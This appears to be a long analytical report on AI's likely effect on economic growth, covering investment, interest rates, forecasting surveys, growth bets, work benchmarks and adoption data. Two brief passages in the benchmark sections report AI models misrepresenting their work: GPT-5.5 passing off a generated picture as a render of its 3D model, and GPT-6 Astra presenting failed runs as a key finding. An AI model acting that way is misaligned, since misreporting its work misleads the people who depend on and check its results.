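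Racing could also inflate the spending, because if each company hopes to win most of the market, together they will build more than it needs. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation as though each company expected to be the only survivor. The required jump remains high, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But a company that expects to take over its rivals' customers has a reason to expand even if AI's productivity doesn't rise at all. With five equal companies, the winner would need to grow to five times its present size. The calculation doesn't separate that motive from a belief in better AI.

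A lower required return would have a similar effect. If enthusiasm had lowered the return investors demand from 15 to 10 percent, a 2.2-fold jump would have been enough to justify the same amount of capital (calculated). Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen. Still, borrowing now pays for part of the boom. Meta raised $29.9 billion from bonds in November 2025, and Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme three months later. The amount of CoreWeave's equipment financed by suppliers such as Nvidia grew 12.5-fold in 2025.

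In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that the bubble had peaked. He pointed to cash shortages at important AI firms, a growing price war, strained private lenders, and higher energy and interest costs. He also expects AI's effect on productivity to disappoint, in which case the boom could not last even with easy financing. Wachter and Wachter accept that if the productivity gain does not appear, the building programme will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

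Companies may instead expect a larger productivity gain than their spending suggests. Cautious managers may invest too little, and companies with market power may limit capacity to keep prices high.

### Railways and telecoms

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP in the late 1990s. AI investment was still below that share in 2025 but is forecast to rise well above it in 2026. Telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than later demand justified, even though the internet became as important as they had hoped.

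Wachter and Wachter prefer the comparison with American railways. The network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Owners abandoned 63 percent of that, but mostly decades later, after cars and highways had taken their traffic. GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, which Wachter and Wachter take as a sign that the gain was real. But that is only 1.7 percent a year, no faster than American incomes have grown since, so it doesn't show how much the railways added.

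An AI bust would leave less behind than the railway or telecom busts did. Track and cable last for decades, so they can still be used if demand arrives years late, but chips soon become outdated. Chips and other short-lived equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and buildings and power connections make up the rest. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

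### What interest rates should show

Bond prices offer a test that doesn't depend on technology companies' judgement. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the idea that people prefer steady consumption to feast and famine. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people think this way, savings become scarce and real interest rates rise. In the simplest case,

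real interest rate = impatience + (1/*σ*) × expected growth

Impatience is how much people discount the future merely because it comes later. Growth here means growth in consumption per person, and *σ* measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. Economists usually put *σ* between 0.2 and 2. If impatience is 1 percent, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent causes an easily visible increase in the real rate: from 3 to 11 percent if *σ* is 1, from 2 to 6 percent if *σ* is 2, and from 5 to 21 percent if *σ* is 0.5.

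Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise real interest rates, because people would have no reason to save. In the first version of their argument, a January 2023 online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this rules out that markets confidently expect 30 percent growth any time soon. He said growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in interest rates, which central banks' fight against inflation has probably also pushed up.

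"Confident" is important here, because the equation assumes that people know what growth will be. Suppose instead that investors expect either 2 percent or 10 percent growth for the next 30 years, again with impatience at 1 percent and *σ* at 1. The 30-year real rate would then be (calculated):

| Chance of 10 percent growth, percent | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real rate, percent | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.0 |

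If investors believed there was a 10 percent chance of an AI boom that would make the economy about ten times as large as otherwise, the real interest rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. A safe bond pays the same amount with or without the boom, but people need the money much more without it, so the future without the boom largely determines the bond's price.

### Do rates follow growth?

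Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between real rates and growth. Chow and colleagues argue that many of those studies measured real rates badly by estimating expected inflation from past inflation. Their own study used inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so the yield (the return to a buyer who holds the bond until it is repaid) is close to a real rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so there are few independent observations.

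They also compared real rates with professional growth forecasts for up to 89 countries, and treated new patents as unexpected good news about growth. In both cases, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. But these tests involve ordinary differences in growth, so applying the result to 10 or 30 percent growth is a large extrapolation.

The theory has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that if growth keeps bringing new products people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, so they would keep saving. The same could happen if people care only about how much they consume relative to others. Rates could also fall if AI makes the future more uncertain, because people save more when they are worried.

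### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields move when AI companies release new models. If good news about AI raises expected growth, yields should rise. Instead, long-term yields fell around the dates of 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The fall averaged more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

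They used the forecasting platform Metaculus to separate good news from bad. Its users' median date for the first general AI system moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields clearly fell only around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier, which is the opposite of what the simple equation predicts.

The finding holds up under several checks, including comparing the releases with randomly chosen dates and leaving out any single release. It is weaker over longer periods, partly because 16 of the 30 release dates fell in 2025 and the periods around them overlap. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear response to the releases. This is puzzling for Nvidia, which sells chips to many AI developers and whose profits should depend on AI far more than government bonds do. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*,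 found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. They therefore consider explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth.

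Safe interest rates could be low even if AGI speeds up growth, because the gains may go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Others may expect to earn less from their work, so they save more and hold the savings in safe bonds. Rates could also be low if wealthy owners of AI companies save most of their gains, which would make savings plentiful.

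Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of annual growth would cut US government debt from 120 to about 65 percent of GDP over 30 years. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

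### Why the safe rate might rise by only half a point

Wachter and Wachter also calculate that, in their own model with a typical dislike of risk, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, even if they assume AI already makes up the whole economy. The jumps add about 3.7 percentage points to expected growth (calculated), so under the simple equation with *σ* at 1, the safe rate would rise by the same amount.

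The difference comes from how the growth arrives. In the model, a jump has a 4 percent chance of happening each year after 2030. People can't count on one, and a safe bond is most valuable to them if it doesn't come. The return they require on shares in the whole economy rises by 3.7 percentage points, but only half a point of that is a higher safe rate, and the rest compensates them for risk. If people minded risk less, the safe rate would rise by about 2 points.

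In the moderate scenario, where AI makes up 8 percent of output, the safe rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. A real rate of 2.75 percent is therefore compatible with $755 billion of AI investment in a year if the companies expect something like the 1990s boom. That rate is much harder to reconcile with a widespread, confident belief among investors that AGI will soon bring growth of 10 percent or more and that they will share in it.

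## Forecasts by economists, AI developers and the public

Market prices combine what investors expect from AI with how much they dislike risk, and the two are hard to separate. Researchers avoid that problem by surveying people directly. They can also ask how much faster the economy would grow if AI could do most work by 2030, which no market price reveals. Economists in a large survey expected growth of 3.3 percent a year in that scenario, less than one percentage point above what they expect anyway.

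### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

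The researchers found most of the economists through publications on AI or growth, conference programmes and the faculties of leading departments. They picked research and engineering staff at random from companies that develop or apply the most advanced models. Experts earned $100 an hour, and the survey took about eight hours on average.

Respondents gave an overall forecast and then one for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or even days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid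 scenario therefore comes close to AGI, although people may still do some tasks better, and those tasks could hold back the rest.

These are the economists' median forecasts, with the average probability they gave each scenario:

| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, percent | | 39 | 47 | 14 |
| GDP growth, 2025–2029, percent a year | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
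| Labour share of income in 2030, percent | 54.3 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Unemployment in 2030, percent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, percent | 10 | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, percent | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61 percent, yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the 2021–2025 average of 2.4 percent. The low probability they gave rapid progress explains little of why the increase is so small. Raising that probability from 14 to 50 percent, with nothing else changed, would lift their overall forecast only to about 2.8 percent (calculated). Raising it to 100 percent would lift the current forecast by just 0.8 percentage points.

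Timing explains part of the result. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, while the growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, when AI would still be gaining many of those abilities. The forecasts for 2045–2049 don't have this problem:

| Median forecast of GDP growth, percent a year | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
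| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year about 15 years after machines overtake people at most tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth settles at 18 percent once machines can do every task. The economists do expect large changes in work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have or want a job falls from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Labour productivity then grows by 4 percent a year, but fewer people are working.

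They are also much less sure about this scenario. The median economist gives an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s will be between 1 and 7 percent. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent. Respondents with the highest overall forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs before 2030, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study.

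Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption fits their forecast for 2030 better than the one for 2050, because they expect AI to assist with only 24 percent of work hours by 2030, even after rapid progress, but 62 percent by 2050.

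Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Respondents could win prizes for insightful reasoning, but not for accuracy. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

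### A larger survey of the public

Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI alongside its work on the scenario model. Views varied widely, but the median answers fit the substantial scenario, in which GDP by 2030 is about 8 percent higher than it would be without AI and employment in cognitive occupations is 4 percent lower.

The public in the FRI study was far more cautious. Growth of 2.4 percent a year for five years would leave GDP only 2 percent higher than growth of 2 percent would (calculated). Different methods may explain much of the gap. Karger and colleagues asked people for a growth rate and showed them the historical record, whereas Anthropic's model produced the 8 percent. People's views about AI may imply more growth than they would predict if asked for a number.

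In a later FRI survey, about four in five respondents in each group thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

### What AI developers predict

The best-known forecasts from people in the AI industry are much higher:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 2024 | Growth could reach 30 percent a year "and beyond" in the coming decade | An essay, *Situational Awareness* |
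| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | February 2026 | AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year | Remarks in *The New York Times* |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | August 2026 | Economic "doublings" in the 2030s | A social media post |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | September 2026 | US growth of about 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more" | A self-described guess |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | October 2026 | US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 | Probably Anthropic's extreme scenario |

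Moll and Imas collected the first three figures, and Musk's comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026). Most of these figures came without a model. Aschenbrenner does argue for his, saying that AI would automate research and then physical work, through robots that build more robots. The growth models described earlier use the same mechanism, but he doesn't calculate 30 percent from it in his essay.

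Clark's figure is almost the same as the $44.4 trillion in Anthropic's extreme scenario, to which Anthropic has not assigned a probability. EconoTimes reports that Clark's claim was about "singularity-like conditions" and that he called the prospect outlandish. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also described what could happen, so their numbers are not median forecasts or directly comparable with the economists' 2.5 percent.

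Douglas's forecast is the hardest to interpret. Moll and Imas take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings within the decade would require only 15 percent a year.

Judging by the FRI study, these figures also aren't typical of the industry, though only 27 of the study's AI experts work at AI companies and nearly half work in policy. Even with rapid progress, the median expert put the top of the 80 percent range for the late 2040s at 9.3 percent, which is below Amodei's whole range. Researchers who build models with explosive growth don't always expect it soon either. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's GATE model, said he didn't personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

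Developers see new models before anyone else, which helps them predict what AI will be able to do but helps much less in predicting how quickly hospitals or building firms will use it. They also benefit if investors expect rapid growth.

### Betting on 15 percent

Moll and Imas agree with the developers about the technology. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think the predicted explosion in its capabilities is already happening. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth over the next 10 to 15 years is higher than the median economist in the FRI study expects after rapid progress. But they reject double-digit growth within that period, for the economic reasons covered earlier.

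In August 2026 Moll found people willing to bet against him. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached up to a year before. Using the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

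Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. In parallel bets at the same odds, Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. By November, Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined the fast-growth side, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

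At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. People who care only about the expected money would take the fast-growth side if they thought the chance was higher and Moll's side if they thought it was lower, so neither side has to believe the chance is 20 percent.

The break-even point changes if people value extra money less once they are rich, as in the theory of interest rates. Suppose a bettor expects to be twice as rich after an AI boom and would then value each extra dollar half as much. Betting on fast growth would be worthwhile only if the chance of winning were above one third (calculated).

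The bet is also about a more extreme outcome than the one Amodei forecasts. If the economy grew by 12 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, Amodei's forecast would be right, but Moll would still win the bet. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where total growth is 15.4 percent in 2030, growth per person would barely clear or narrowly miss the bet's threshold.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet as a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll. An earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, set a higher threshold but allowed more time. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders, also at four to one, that world output or energy use would rise by 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. They set the stakes in shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, so the payout would rise if an AI boom lifted share prices. This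 partly solves the problem that Barnett would win the money when it mattered least.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had close to 2,000 signatories.

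They said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They said both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards were possible, and called for research and for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement contains no growth rate, probability or prediction that AGI will arrive. An economist who expects 2.5 percent growth and sees a 14 percent chance of rapid progress could sign it without contradiction. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad support to this vagueness. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, describes the statement as one contribution to an unsettled debate about the pace and scale of change.

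The signatories' reasons differ. Korinek warned that AI may leave societies only a few years to adapt. Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is among the lowest, signed because he wants to change the direction of AI development, so his signature does not imply that he has raised his forecast. He called the industry's focus on AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

The economist John Cochrane objected to the call for action. He said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and argued that policymakers would be steering a technology before they understood its effects.

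### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. In his view, they mostly agree about AI's current effects, how quickly firms adopt technology, and how well AI output can replace human work. The task-based estimates support his conclusion, since most of them hold AI's abilities nearly constant, while the models that predict explosive growth assume that machines learn to do everything.

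The low forecasts in his compendium are also less independent than they look. International Monetary Fund economists estimated that AI would add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth in Europe, using Acemoglu's framework and his figures for the share of tasks worth automating and the labour saved. The European Central Bank published a euro-area estimate of 0.3 points based on the same framework. The BIS took its 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and another earlier paper. When institutions reach similar numbers from shared assumptions, their agreement is little evidence that those assumptions are right.

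Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's conclusion and came to the opposite one. Economists had given a range as well as a median for growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. From these answers, the researchers worked out how much of the total variation in the forecasts came from each source. For growth up to 2030:

| Source of variation | Share, percent |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 84 |
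| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3 |

The economists' answers show why the last figure is so small. The middle half of their estimates put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent. Moving from the lower figure to the higher raises expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points (calculated), because forecast growth differs so little between the scenarios. But when economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

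Members of another FRI panel, surveyed in February 2026, considered rapid progress more likely than the economists and experts in the main study did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Cunningham compared published models, in which each modeller chooses how capable AI becomes. Karger and colleagues mainly analysed the answers of economists, who all received the same descriptions of AI. Few economists in that survey expect explosive growth under any scenario, so the results can't explain why Aschenbrenner and Acemoglu disagree.

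Respondents may also have had different AI capabilities in mind. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the ambiguity had little effect on measured disagreement. But if many economists assumed less capable robots than the scenario described, physical tasks would remain bottlenecks, and the 3.5 percent forecast would apply to AI well short of AGI.

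Anthropic's extreme scenario suggests that economic factors still matter a great deal. It assumes no advances in robotics, yet GDP ends up 32 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. In the FRI study, five years of growth at the rapid scenario's rate would leave GDP only 6.5 percent higher than growth at the slow scenario's rate (calculated). Much of the gap between the two results must come from how quickly firms adopt AI and how much they save by using it.

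AI Frontiers divides the dispute into three questions. One is whether AI can learn work that has no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient or hiring someone. Acemoglu treats such "hard" tasks as a lasting barrier, whereas Korinek expects AI to move up a continuous scale of difficulty. This disagreement is mainly about AI's abilities. Another question is whether regulation, liability and habit will slow adoption, which is mainly about institutions. The third is whether AI can automate research, which depends both on its abilities and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

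Different starting beliefs may also explain some of the disagreement. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests them as a possible reason the two groups stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. Several economists in the FRI study doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it. People who start from that record need much stronger evidence to expect such growth than people who start from the world's long history of accelerating growth.

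### Which predictions can be checked soon

GDP growth in the next few years will do little to show which forecasts are right. Growth of 4 percent in 2027, as Musk forecasts, would be striking, but the median economist gives a 10 percent chance that growth will average at least 4 percent over 2025–2029, even without assuming rapid AI progress, and growth varies more in single years than in five-year averages. EconoTimes reports that the labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That would exceed most official forecasts but remain far below Amodei's range.

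The FRI study contains better early tests. Economists expect AI to assist with 8 percent of work hours in 2030 if AI progress is slow and 24 percent if it is rapid. Their forecasts for AI's share of electricity use also differ threefold between the two scenarios. Both measures should change before output does. If AI use reached the rapid scenario's level early while economic growth stayed near 2 percent, slow adoption would no longer explain the low growth.

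AI Frontiers proposes watching adoption in health care and other regulated industries, where institutional barriers should matter most. For research, it suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. In May 2026 it judged that these measures favoured the sceptics, since scientific productivity had not visibly accelerated, but noted that effects on research take a long time to appear.

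AI Frontiers' wage test is less useful because its two outcomes could happen at once. Under the test, a fall in copywriters' pay while nurses and tradespeople remain valuable would favour Acemoglu, and a rapid narrowing of pay gaps between occupations would favour Korinek. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages fall in cognitive occupations and rise in the others, which would narrow the gap between office workers and electricians while making electricians more valuable.

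## Paid work done by AI, adoption and revenue

Tests of AI on paid work, surveys of who uses it, and the revenue of AI companies could provide the first points on a growth curve for AGI. They currently give very different impressions. By November 2026 an AI model could complete 41 percent of the projects in a test of freelance work, yet that summer most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown more than fiftyfold in under three years but was only about 0.1 percent of world output.

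### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D product models and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

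An AI agent gets the brief and the files the freelancer worked from, and submits a finished product without asking questions. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version. The project counts as automated if a majority decide that the AI's version is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. This is a strict standard, since some clients would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

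| Date | Best model or agent | Projects automated, percent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled about every three months (calculated), and it can double only once more.

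In the first round, almost half of the AI submissions were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the brief required eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a total of almost $144,000. That is 1.2 percent by value, which is lower than the share of projects it completed.

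Better testing conditions explain part of the rise since then. The first agents had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that checked their work and sent it back for revision (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The models also improved. In that round, GPT-5.5 automated 6.3 percent of projects and Claude Opus 4.8 automated 8.3 percent, both well below Fable 5's rate.

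Even when AI can do a project, it may cost more than a freelancer. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each acceptable result cost up to $950 in computing (calculated), more than the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the same budget would come to at most about $360 per acceptable result. The client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

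AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it accepted 18 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current AI agents do badly.

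### What one-off projects leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires interacting with the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. They also excluded physical work, jobs whose results take time to judge, and anything evaluators couldn't easily assess in a web browser, such as back-end software. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video and audio, where AI is weaker than it is with text.

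Scores depend heavily on the kind of work. In February 2026, the best model automated only 4 percent of the Remote Labor Index, and the best score on a test of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks was 30 percent. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, the best model matched or beat professionals 74 percent of the time.

Brand and Burnham compared the three tests and point out that all of them require a single result, with no discussion along the way. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also provide exactly the information needed. In an office, people often discover what they want only after seeing a draft, and they have to work within their company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time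 delegating and checking them, as programmers already do.

The 41 percent is a success rate on a selected set of projects, and it doesn't show how many clients have hired AI instead of a freelancer. It therefore can't be used as the share of tasks in Acemoglu's formula or in Anthropic's scenario model.

### Epoch AI's workplace test

Epoch AI has tried to measure what the one-off projects miss by testing models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its staff grade the results against the requirements a human colleague would have to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

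In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but no model met the full employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

A model could average 82 percent without finishing a single task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82 percent chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 only 2 percent of the time. At 97 percent per requirement, it would meet all 20 54 percent of the time (calculated). Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in quality could suddenly make many tasks ready to automate.

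The mistakes that remain can also be serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which could have misled anyone who didn't check the experiment.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why AI's economic effect lags behind its test scores, since a person still has to find and fix every mistake. That is probably only part of the explanation, because in the experiments Acemoglu used, much weaker models saved customer-service agents and writers a good deal of time without doing their whole jobs.

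Epoch also removes tasks from the test as AI masters them. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. A score of zero finished tasks therefore applies only to work that was still difficult for AI, at one research organization with demanding standards.

### Who uses AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from 18 to 78 percent for the end of 2025, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys:

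| Measure | Percent |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41 |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54 |
| Workers whose firm uses AI of any kind | 78 |

Most of the range comes from firm size. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore gives a much lower figure than one that weights firms by their workforce. The highest figure also comes from business leaders, who may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

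Measured adoption also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked about any business function instead, the reported share of manufacturers using AI rose by 7.5 percentage points, to about 12 percent (calculated). The new question caused this jump, so the two series are not directly comparable.

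Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Payment records give a much higher figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites an index by Ramp, a corporate card company, in which more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. The index covers only Ramp's customers, which may be unusually quick to adopt new software, but it misses free tools and AI features built into other products.

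### How much they use it

Most of these figures count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12 percent used it daily. Both shares had grown by about a third in a year. When the Atlanta Fed asked business executives about their own use, 35 percent said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for one to five hours.

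If the 41 percent of workers who use AI used it for an average of two hours in a 40-hour week, AI would assist with about 2 percent of all working hours (calculated). The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected 8 percent by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 24 percent if it is rapid. To reach 24 percent, hours of use would have to grow about twelvefold in five years. The share of workers using AI can't triple from 41 percent, so the average user would also have to use it for more hours.

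In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms were not using AI intensively, or at all.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. People who do very similar work differ so much in whether they use AI that its technical ability to do a task is a poor guide to actual use. This gap also means that use could grow considerably without better models, as the remaining workers catch up with their colleagues.

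Bick and colleagues also find that measures of AI use based on chat records assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. Anthropic's estimate of how much work was within AI's reach in mid-2026 uses such records, so it may be misleading about which occupations AI affects.

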